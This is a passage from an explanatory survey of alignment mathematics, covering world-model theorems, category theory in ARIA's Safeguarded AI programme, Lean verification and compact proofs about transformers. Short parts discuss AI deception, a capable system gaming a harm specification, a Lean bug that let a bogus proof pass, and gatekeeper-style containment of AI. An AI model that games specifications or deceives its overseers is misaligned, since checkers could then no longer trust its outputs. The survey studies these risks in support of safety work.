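√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

If *P* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for *n* = 101 and 0.007 for *n* = 10,001.

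The proof gives the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent must press it 100 times and can choose between two goals: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 29, "more than 29" has a probability of 0.54, so an optimal agent chooses it. When *r* is 30, "at most 30" has a probability of 0.55, so the agent switches. The switch happens at the median number of openings, which places the probability that a press opens the door between about 0.297 and 0.307. A less reliable agent might switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

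For agents that care only about the next step, by contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

Most agents are somewhere between these extremes. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent with a single reward function in an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. If every environment is equally likely in advance, learning the optimal policy gives exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the actual environment. The proof uses symmetry, much like the power-seeking theorems. Swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where a different policy is optimal, so each of the *m*ⁿ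 policies is optimal in an equal share of environments.

With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full model has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. Listing one action for each state already takes about 46 bits, so the policy reveals little beyond which actions are best. An agent with one fixed goal may therefore know much less about its world than a general agent.

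Two papers extend these results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) allows for agents that can't see the whole state, and requires competence only at goals with two alternatives. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives selection theorems for robust decisions under uncertainty.

### What happens in trained systems

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle. This is encouraging, but the environment was far smaller than anything a language model deals with.

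Evidence also comes from inside networks. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study of a small GPT model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations represented the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* surveys similar findings for numbers, days and months in language models, and the belief states found in transformers are another example. These results make shared concepts more plausible, but they don't test whether those concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy. *The Pragmascope Idea* proposes a tool to extract the natural summaries from one trained network so that researchers could compare them with those from another.

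The world-model theorems show that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the 2025 theorem. This is a serious gap for safety, because a developer who wants to know what an AI expects to happen needs to find the model that drives its decisions. Richens and colleagues partly address it by showing that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, even if they are false.

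### How much a contributor needs

A reader can follow most of this work with undergraduate probability and a few weeks of information theory. The world-model theorems also require Markov decision processes and the binomial distribution, and the 2024 result requires causal graphs.

Proving new results about latents takes more practice than knowledge. A contributor has to manipulate entropies as fluently as ordinary algebra and know which terms to drop without making a bound useless. Graphical models help because a single diagram can replace several lines of conditional independence statements. Wentworth and Lorell list rules for combining these diagrams. For example, if a distribution approximately fits two graphs that allow the same ordering of the variables, it also approximately fits any graph that takes each variable's incoming arrows from one or the other. The error for the new graph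 is at most the sum of the errors for the original two.

Condensation uses the same tools but has more notation, because every subset of the variables can have its own latent. Eisenstat's paper contains forty pages of mathematics, so newcomers may prefer to start with the more accessible *Elementary condensation*.

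## Is category theory useful for alignment?

Category theory has so far given alignment researchers a common language and some modelling software, but hardly any theorems about AI systems. It studies things that can be combined, such as functions, proofs and physical processes, and translations that preserve how they combine. Its supporters think safety arguments about large systems will need it, because engineers can only understand such systems by combining what they know about the parts. People who work on debate, interpretability or natural latents usually don't need it.

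### Categories, functors and composition

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z combine into an arrow from X to Z, called their composite. Combining three successive arrows gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is combined first. Every object also has an identity arrow, and combining another arrow with it leaves that other arrow unchanged.

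For example, the objects could be sets of possible states and the arrows could be random processes. A string diagram draws each process as a box and whatever passes between processes as a wire. This one describes a fire alarm, with the boxes in bold:

room → **sensor** → reading → **bell** → sound

The sensor reads "hot" with probability 0.9 if there is a fire and 0.05 if there isn't. The bell rings with probability 0.95 after a "hot" reading and never after a "cool" one. Composing the two processes means multiplying their transition matrices, so the bell rings with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 in a fire and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 without one.

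A functor translates one category into another and preserves identities and composition. Suppose an inspector replaces every probability in the fire alarm with "possible" or "impossible". She gets the same result whether she does this before or after combining the boxes, so this translation is a functor.

An analysis that is a functor can be done part by part, which is the main reason safety researchers are interested in functors. Replacing each process with its most likely result is not a functor. Suppose one process outputs *x* with probability 0.4, and *y* and *z* with probability 0.3 each. The next process turns *x* into "safe" and the other two into "unsafe". Taking the most likely result at each step gives "safe", but the most likely result of the whole system is "unsafe", with probability 0.6.

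Multiplying these matrices does not require category theory. A fair test of any application of category theory is whether it has produced a theorem or tool that simpler mathematics had not.

### Cartesian frames

Many models of agency, including AIXI, fix the boundary between agent and environment in advance. Scott Garrabrant designed Cartesian frames to let researchers move this boundary. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives switching between levels of description as a second aim.

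Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set of acts, a set of environment states and a rule that gives the outcome *a* · *e* of each act *a* in each state *e*. A small frame is a table. In this one, an agent decides whether to ask for chocolate, and the numbers show how much it enjoys its snack:

| | Only fruit available | Fruit and chocolate available |
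|---|---|---|
| **Ask for chocolate** | 2 | 3 |
| **Don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

The original table has four columns, because the fruit may be an apple or an orange. The agent enjoys both equally, so replacing each snack with its enjoyment value makes the columns match in pairs. Merging the duplicates leaves two columns. The replacement is a functor from frames about snacks to frames about enjoyment.

An arrow from one frame to another consists of two functions. The function *g* turns acts of the first agent into acts of the second, and *h* turns environments of the second frame into environments of the first. They must satisfy

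*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*

for every act *a* of the first agent and every environment *f* of the second, where ⋆ gives outcomes in the second frame. For instance, there is an arrow to the table above from the frame of an agent that has promised not to ask for chocolate. Garrabrant and his co-authors call such an agent, which has fewer options in the same environment, an additive subagent.

A member of a team is a multiplicative subagent. Suppose Ann and Ben want to move a table that may be light enough for one person or heavy enough to need both. As a team, they have four acts (each lifts or doesn't) and two environments (the table is light or heavy). Ann alone has two acts and four environments, since Ben's choice is now part of her environment. Two of these environments are equivalent for her, because the table moves exactly when she lifts, whether Ben lifts a heavy table or ignores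 a light one. That leaves three distinct situations, in which her help is unnecessary, decisive or useless.

The paper's main theorem is that every subagent arises in two steps. The larger agent first gives up some of its options, then part of the remaining choice moves into the environment.

"Cartesian Frames", by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives two equivalent definitions of a subagent, one using arrows and one using functions of several inputs. The arrow definition makes it very easy to prove that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. But the proof of the main theorem uses only the other definition, and the frames are Chu spaces, which mathematicians had already studied. Category theory therefore helped to organise the ideas but wasn't essential to the result. The paper leaves open how far a fully categorical treatment would simplify proofs. Its framework doesn't yet include probabilities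 over environments, so it can't express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

Garrabrant soon moved on to another framework, finite factored sets, which uses partitions of a set to study causality and time. He discusses it in AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021).

### Probability with and without numbers

Categorical probability can define familiar ideas without mentioning numbers, using rules about combining, copying and discarding random processes. For example, a process is deterministic if copying its output has the same effect as copying its input and running it separately on each copy. A coin toss is not deterministic, because copying one result gives two heads or two tails, while two tosses can also give one of each. One proof from these rules can cover both finite probability tables and continuous distributions, but many of the results generalize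 classical theorems.

Category theory offers a clearer gain when the random object is itself a function. Suppose a program picks a function from numbers to numbers at random and then evaluates it at a random point. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that ordinary measure theory cannot handle this for all measurable functions at once. Quasi-Borel spaces, a replacement for the usual spaces of measure theory, make this possible. Researchers invented them in 2017 while looking for a category in which the functions between two spaces always form another space. Statisticians, however, often avoid the problem by considering only continuous functions. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) lists a project by Ohad Kammar to build a language for random processes on quasi-Borel spaces.

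Imprecise probability, which uses credal sets, is hard to represent with string diagrams. Suppose a guard hides a key in one of two drawers, nobody can assign a probability to the guard's choice, and a searcher tosses a fair coin to choose a drawer. If the guard chooses first, the searcher succeeds with probability ½. If the guard chooses after seeing the coin, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. A string diagram with two unconnected boxes doesn't specify which comes first, but the usual way of combining credal sets gives different answers for the two orders.

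One remedy is to name the guard's choice and hold it fixed while averaging over the coin, which gives ½ either way. A game theorist would reach the same answer by stating what the guard knows when choosing. The diagram helps by making the ambiguity harder to miss, but simpler mathematics can resolve it. Sam Staton's team at Oxford is studying imprecise probability to bound the probability of unsafe behaviour.

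### World models that fit together

Both Kammar's and Staton's projects received money from ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. World models come in many forms, including differential equations, Markov processes and circuit diagrams, and the category theorists were to design a language that could combine them. According to *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) by John Baez, a mathematician who follows the programme from outside, the reasoning is that software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify.

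*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) presents the central theory. It covers two ways of relating systems, wiring them together and mapping one to another, such as a detailed model to a simpler one. Petri nets are one of its two main examples. A Petri net has places that hold tokens and events that use up some tokens and produce others. In a net for a car factory, an event could use one engine and four wheels to produce a car. A wheel factory's net also has a place for wheels, so an engineer can join the two nets there. If she simplifies both nets without changing how they treat wheels, she should get the same model whether she simplifies or joins first. The theory makes this consistency a general rule for many types of system.

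Random behaviour is harder to combine because knowing how each of two systems behaves doesn't determine how they behave together when they share a wire. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) uses a construction that makes the two systems independent given what they share, much like the mediation condition for natural latents. This fills a gap in the theory, but the paper describes the use of such models for safer AI as "still hypothetical at this stage".

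Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, take up a problem closer to engineering. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that keeps falling as a system runs and so proves that the system settles down. Two stable systems can become unstable when connected. Suppose *x* and *y* measure how far two machines are from their targets, and each machine disturbs the other:

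d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 2*y* and d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 2*x*.

Either machine would settle down alone, but together *x* + *y* grows exponentially. If the 2s were 0.5s, the pair would be stable. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a guarantee about its output that holds as long as its inputs stay within limits, and the engineer checks that the guarantees are compatible. Control theory's "small-gain" theorem already covers simple cases like these two machines. A categorical theorem would pass the test if it covered combinations of systems that the older methods can't handle.

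### How ARIA's plan changed

*Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (Azimuth, November 2025), a post on Baez's blog, reported that all but a few of the theory teams had been cut off from the main project and could now do whatever they wanted. Until then, Myers was supposed to integrate all their formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. The project would now concentrate on software for programming with categories, Libkind and Myers's theory, and example applications. Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were to write a 300-page account of the whole system by September 2026.

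Most of the teams seem to have kept their funding. Of the nine category theory projects Baez listed in February 2025, ARIA's *Funded projects* marks six as active and three, including Kammar's, as closed. It gives no reasons for the closures, and a closed project may have finished.

ARIA also dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems that would use the new tools. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead. Later, ARIA cancelled a second round of applications to physical systems, such as power grids, and made cybersecurity its main focus. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser.

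*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, still describes "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as the programme's bet. She hopes for something like the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of modern databases. But she now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple has since moved towards an approach that relies on aligned AI systems forming defensive coalitions. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he still sees proof infrastructure as essential.

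The programme has produced papers and early software. Its online notebook, hosted by the research lab Ink & Switch, presents an extended kind of Petri net, with models of a gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. It also presents alifib, an experimental language and proof assistant in which the programs are diagrams. Neither is a safety result about an advanced AI system. The stated reasons for the change of plan were AI progress and politics, so the change is not evidence that the mathematics failed. The smaller number of teams in the main project is more worrying, because a common language was supposed to make different formalisms easier to combine.

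### Do safety arguments need it?

The case for category theory rests on the size of the systems people want to verify. Suppose a system is a chain of 20 components, and the model of each component gets the probability of any event wrong by at most 0.001. Elementary probability is enough to prove that the model of the whole chain is wrong by at most 0.02, without testing every combination of states. But real systems also have feedback, continuous physics, software and neural networks, each with its own kind of model. Ammann argues that all these models are diagrams in the categorical sense, so one language can describe them all.

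Matteo Capucci, who works on the programme, defended it in a comment on Baez's post. He calls the work "next-gen control theory" and thinks it could help to manage processes such as balancing electricity grids. He acknowledges that a lot of it is "putting together already existing things" and says the innovation is mostly in doing all of it at once. By this account, the programme should be judged as engineering, and a useful tool would justify it even without a new theorem.

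Baez himself has stayed out of the programme, mainly for ethical reasons. He is glad that ARIA pays category theorists to work on safety instead of AI capabilities, but worries about how people might use the results. In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View* (2026), a forum thread, he says the programme is about telling an AI exactly what to do and checking that it did so, and is "not exactly about 'AI alignment'".

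Alex, a commenter on Baez's earlier post, objected that this treats neural networks as black boxes. He wants a theory of what happens inside them because they can be deceptive. Baez replied that Dalrymple was designing the box that contains the AI, not the AI itself. This division of labour is reasonable when people can specify the task precisely, as with a firewall. It helps much less with an AI that gives advice or does open-ended research, because nobody can write down a full specification or a reliable model of everyone the AI affects.

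Composition also requires known parts with known connections. Engineers have these for a power grid, but interpretability researchers are still trying to find them in a language model. Jonty Male, another participant in the forum thread, says that agent foundations increasingly uses applied category theory, including in work on natural latents and infra-Bayesianism. However, the main theorems in those two areas rely on entropy inequalities and convex analysis. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* describes a meeting of AI safety researchers and applied category theorists as early as May 2021, but results about real AI systems are still scarce.

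How much category theory someone needs depends on what they want to do. Understanding Cartesian frames requires little more than tables and functions. Extending Libkind and Myers's theory requires double categories and operads, which few undergraduates meet, and even people who have studied some algebraic topology can find expositions of category theory hard to follow. The programme's researchers are also building their ideas into CatColab, a modelling platform that, according to *ACT for modeling*, is meant for scientists in general. Using it should require much less category theory than extending the theory does.

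## What do proof assistants and formal verification demand?

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a precise description of what it should do, with a computer checking every step of the proof. AI systems can now write very long formal proofs, so the most valuable skill for people is increasingly stating what needs to be proved and checking that the statement is right. The other mathematics they need depends on whether the system is a program, a physical process or a neural network.

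### A world model, a specification and a verifier

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme belongs to a wider family of proposals. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
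- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI operates the machine that can run fast or gently. The world model gives the machine's daily chance of breaking as 10% when it runs fast and 5% when it runs gently. The specification allows at most a 40% chance of breaking within a week. The verifier calculates a chance of 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% for always running fast and 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30% for always running gently, so only the gentle policy passes. If the designers know only that the daily risk of running gently is between 3% and 7%, the verifier can assume 7%. The weekly chance is then 39.8%, so the gentle policy still passes.

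The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output instead of the network that produced it. Each of the three parts can be more or less rigorous. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to one formally derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read.

### How Lean checks a proof

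A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, uses type theory. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "natural number" or "function from numbers to numbers". A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type.

A proof of "*p* and *q*" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "*p* implies *q*" is a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*. A proof of "every number *n* has property *P*" is a function that takes a number *n* and returns a proof of *P*(*n*). The type of the returned proof depends on *n*, so logicians call this dependent type theory.

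This short theorem, adapted from an example in *Lean (proof assistant)*, states that "*p* and *q*" implies "*q* and *p*":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

1. The first line names the theorem and lets *p* and *q* be any two statements, which Lean calls propositions. The claim comes after the second colon, and "by" starts the proof.
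2. "intro h" assumes "*p* and *q*" and gives the name *h* to its proof. The remaining goal is "*q* and *p*".
3. "constructor" splits this goal into two, first *q* and then *p*.
4. "exact h.right" proves *q* with the second half of *h*.
5. "exact h.left" proves *p* with the first half.

The whole proof is equivalent to a function that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order. Commands such as "intro", called tactics, build this function step by step. A small program called the kernel then checks that the function has the right type, so a mistake in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass as long as the kernel is correct. The kernel can also calculate. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that the kernel accepts 1 + 1 = 2 by evaluating both sides.

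People still have to check what a proof relies on. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug that let Lean display a tiny, bogus proof as correct. By Lean's definition, a slice taken from far beyond the end of a piece of text is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The bogus proof combined these two results to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof assumed that the compiled code was correct. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list showed this assumption alongside the three standard axioms.

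The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. Somebody writes the intended theorem in a trusted file, and comparator checks that the submission proves exactly that theorem using only permitted axioms. It can also check the proof with several independently written kernels, which greatly reduces the risk from a single faulty kernel. Comparator can't detect a mistake in the trusted file.

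### Specifications, model checking and neural networks

Writing a specification requires logic and knowledge of the subject. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

Specifications for AI can be much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measure that is easier to specify might usually identify harmful advice, but a capable system that optimises for it could find harmful advice that the measure rates as safe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser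 that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

Model checking verifies a model by exploring every state it can reach. The specification is often written in temporal logic, which can express rules such as "whenever someone presses the stop button, the system is off within two steps". Probabilistic model checkers analyse Markov decision processes. The number of states makes model checking difficult, since 20 components with 10 states each have 10²⁰ combinations. Work on model checking requires logic, algorithms and probability, but not type theory.

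Verifying a neural network usually means bounding its outputs over a range of inputs. Suppose a network has one input *x* between 1 and 2, and two neurons, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(2*x* − 1). Its output is the second neuron minus the first, which equals *x* − 1, so it lies between 0 and 1. Interval bound propagation tracks only the range of each neuron. The first lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 1 and 3, so the method bounds the output between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same *x*.

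Splitting the input range in half raises the lower bound to −0.5, and further splits raise it more. But halving the range of each of 100 inputs creates 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Other methods carry linear expressions in *x* through the network. They find the exact range here, but they have to approximate when a ReLU could be on or off. This work uses linear algebra and optimisation.

Dalrymple notes that researchers have applied formal methods to some networks with more than 100 million parameters, but most of this research proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop, points out that these changes are often small adjustments to pixels, while real cameras operate in rain and fog. Properties that depend on meaning usually have no formula that a verifier could check.

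### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how well a network performs over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so one way to prove a model's accuracy is to try them all.

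Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the models work. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. Because the output depends on a weighted average of the numbers' contributions, it is enough to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on all of these simplified versions of an input, it is right on the input itself. Still shorter proofs handle many small numbers together and assume the worst case for the differences between them.

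| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers, with careful bounds on sums | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group small numbers, with simple bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs differ in how they treat quantities that vary together. Suppose one quantity is 0 when another is 10, and 10 when the other is 0. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of only 0. The careful method avoids much of this loss by moving the shared variation into one of the quantities before taking minimums.

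Better understanding also led to tighter bounds. Some of the proofs replace the matrix that controls attention with a simpler one that varies in only one direction. The closer a model's real matrix was to this form, the higher the accuracy a proof of the same length could guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to score explanations of a network for accuracy and simplicity.

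The approach scales badly because each additional number in the input multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. The researchers could feasibly try every input only for lengths of up to four numbers. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten tokens.

Approximation errors are another obstacle. The attention matrix is a product of four matrices, and replacing the whole product with a simpler matrix causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. In a 50-layer network where each layer could enlarge an error by 10%, the worst case would be a 117-fold increase, even if the errors normally cancelled.

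Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and they suggest settling for heuristic arguments about typical cases. Their transformers also had only one layer and lacked several standard components. The task had an obvious specification, whereas a proof about a chatbot's honesty would first need a definition of honesty.

### A proof about the model, not the world

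If the machine's true daily risk is 8% under gentle running, it has a 44% chance of breaking within a week and violates the specification. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the risk is false. Dalrymple and colleagues mention real cases of this, in which attackers defeated formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough.

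Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ over *n* steps. With an *ε* of 0.1%, the bound is 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Long-term guarantees therefore need extremely accurate models, and somebody has to justify the value of *ε*.

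The paper also argues that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This shows at most that the AI could have such a model, not that people could read or check it. The paper says a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both interpretable and highly accurate. It proposes listing a set of actions each person might take, then requiring the system to be safe whichever they choose. The set has to be large enough to include what people really do, but if it is too large, no useful system will meet the requirement.

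Their third reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing alone, since relying on tests also means assuming that future conditions will resemble past ones. Explicit assumptions can still be false, but monitoring can help. Ammann wants systems to check during use whether observations still fit the model. If they don't, a driverless car could switch to a simpler backup system with weaker assumptions.

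### AI systems that write Lean proofs

Formal proofs used to take specialists years to write. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. The agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. According to Anthropic, people gave only occasional high-level instructions. The next month, FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the original, three-dimensional conjecture. Mathematicians and AI agents had done most of the work in half a month.

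AI systems also formalise new results. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing exotic spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal theorem covers the existence of one such sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The formal theorem does not cover the papers' further result that there are infinitely many. The papers give two proofs, and Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) notes that only one has a Lean version so far.

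*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. The hard part is often the background material. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 theorems from advanced sources and found that success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether a model could construct missing definitions and intermediate results. Alignment theory will probably pose the same difficulty because many of its concepts are new.

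Dalrymple told ARIA that a trusted kernel is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. An AI can still prove the wrong statement.

### Checking what a theorem states

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a misstated theorem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem might state that if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody will be able to prove it.

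By contrast, a statement that is too weak can have a valid proof. For example, a safety theorem about the machine might accidentally assume that the daily risk is both below 5% and above 10%. No machine can meet both conditions, so the theorem is true for every policy but doesn't guarantee that any of them is safe.

Some mismatches are easy to find. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Other statements take far longer to check. A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most intricate definitions. He thinks the existence of the proof is by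 far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

That reasoning works much less well for safety specifications. A specification that leaves out a kind of harm is easier to satisfy, so a successful proof is no evidence that the specification is complete. Anthropic could compare its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with the one already in Mathlib, but no library contains an agreed definition of harm to check a safety specification against.

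Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people audit. She wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and ways for the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable. Quinn Dougherty, replying to Kumar (2025) in *contributing to an open problems list*, suggests building gatekeepers for toy problems so that researchers can practise drawing specifications out of people and interpreting the resulting proofs.

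An auditor needs predicate logic, enough Lean to follow a statement back through its definitions, and good knowledge of the system being verified. Trying simple cases, such as zero or an empty list, will catch many errors. Designing a new proof assistant takes much more type theory, and developing better bounds for neural networks takes more optimisation.

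## What do the published study guides recommend, and where do they disagree?

Every general guide to the mathematics of alignment includes probability, the theory of computation and machine learning. The main disagreement is about abstract mathematics. John Wentworth tells students to skip introductory courses in analysis, algebra and topology, while Vanessa Kosoy assigns chapters on functional analysis, measure-theoretic probability and category theory. Each recommendation suits its author's research, so the right guide for a student depends on which research agenda they choose.

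### The guides and their readers

The oldest is MIRI's research guide, which Soares wrote in 2015 for students and professionals new to agent foundations. Readers start with set theory, computability, logic and probability, then choose one research topic to study in depth. Soares tells them to skip what they already know and to drop any topic or textbook that doesn't interest them. MIRI has hardly updated the guide since then, so it still states that no formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty exists, although Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction in 2016.

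Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) is for students who want to do theoretical work on agency and alignment. It starts with school calculus and programming and continues through linear algebra, differential equations, convex optimisation and information theory. It also includes biology and economics, because cells and markets are existing systems that behave somewhat like agents. Wentworth says that nobody has to study all of it.

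Kosoy's reading list is for people who want to contribute to the learning-theoretic agenda. It starts with eight general mathematics books, most with specific chapters marked, then lists books and papers on learning theory and reinforcement learning. The newest entry is a 2023 paper on the decision-estimation coefficient. The regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents use an adapted form of this coefficient. Kosoy uses the list with the researchers she mentors and has recorded *video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda* to go with it.

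For singular learning theory, the reference entry *Singular Learning Theory* reproduces a reading list from an online seminar called metauni. The list includes Watanabe's textbooks, several master's theses, Shaowei Lin's 2011 doctoral thesis on evaluating the integrals in Bayesian statistics, and some introductory blog posts. It gives no prerequisites and begins with Watanabe's difficult 2009 book. Most newcomers would do better to start with the blog posts.

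In January 2025, Gergely Szucs and Kōshin announced a six-week online course in learning theory. Szucs, the lecturer, has a mathematics PhD and had worked with Kosoy for two years. It was for people with the "mathematical dexterity (not domain knowledge)" of a mathematics graduate, and applicants had to submit solutions to one fairly easy problem and one hard one. Topics included Markov decision processes, bandits and sample complexity, which is the number of examples a learner needs. The organisers planned the course as a trial for a much longer one that would reach infra-Bayesianism. They have no plans to run it again, but the recordings, notes and homework are online as *lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*.

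The broadest set of materials comes from the Iliad Intensive. Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026), in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, released lecture notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions in May. The materials have five clusters:

- **Alignment:** the problem itself, current practice, and the theory of learning a reward from human behaviour.
- **Learning:** statistical learning theory, singular learning theory, training dynamics and data attribution.
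- **Abstractions, representations and interpretability:** sparse autoencoders, belief states and natural latents.
- **Agency:** reinforcement learning, AIXI, agent foundations and world models.
- **Safety guarantees and their limits:** debate, hidden messages and backdoors, and compact proofs about networks.

The course's stated prerequisites are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science. Iliad says the course has more mathematics and less coding than ARENA, a well-known course for alignment engineers.

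Universities have also begun to teach the subject. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) required proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory, along with basic machine learning. The newest course is *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), which began in September at the Fields Institute in Toronto. It is a graduate course with no formal prerequisites, and its first suggested reading is the Iliad materials.

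### Subjects in common

The table compares the four general guides. A dash means that the guide has no separate entry for the subject.

| Subject | Soares | Wentworth's *Study Guide* | Kosoy's list | Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Yes | Yes, mainly Bayesian | Yes, measure-theoretic | Assumed |
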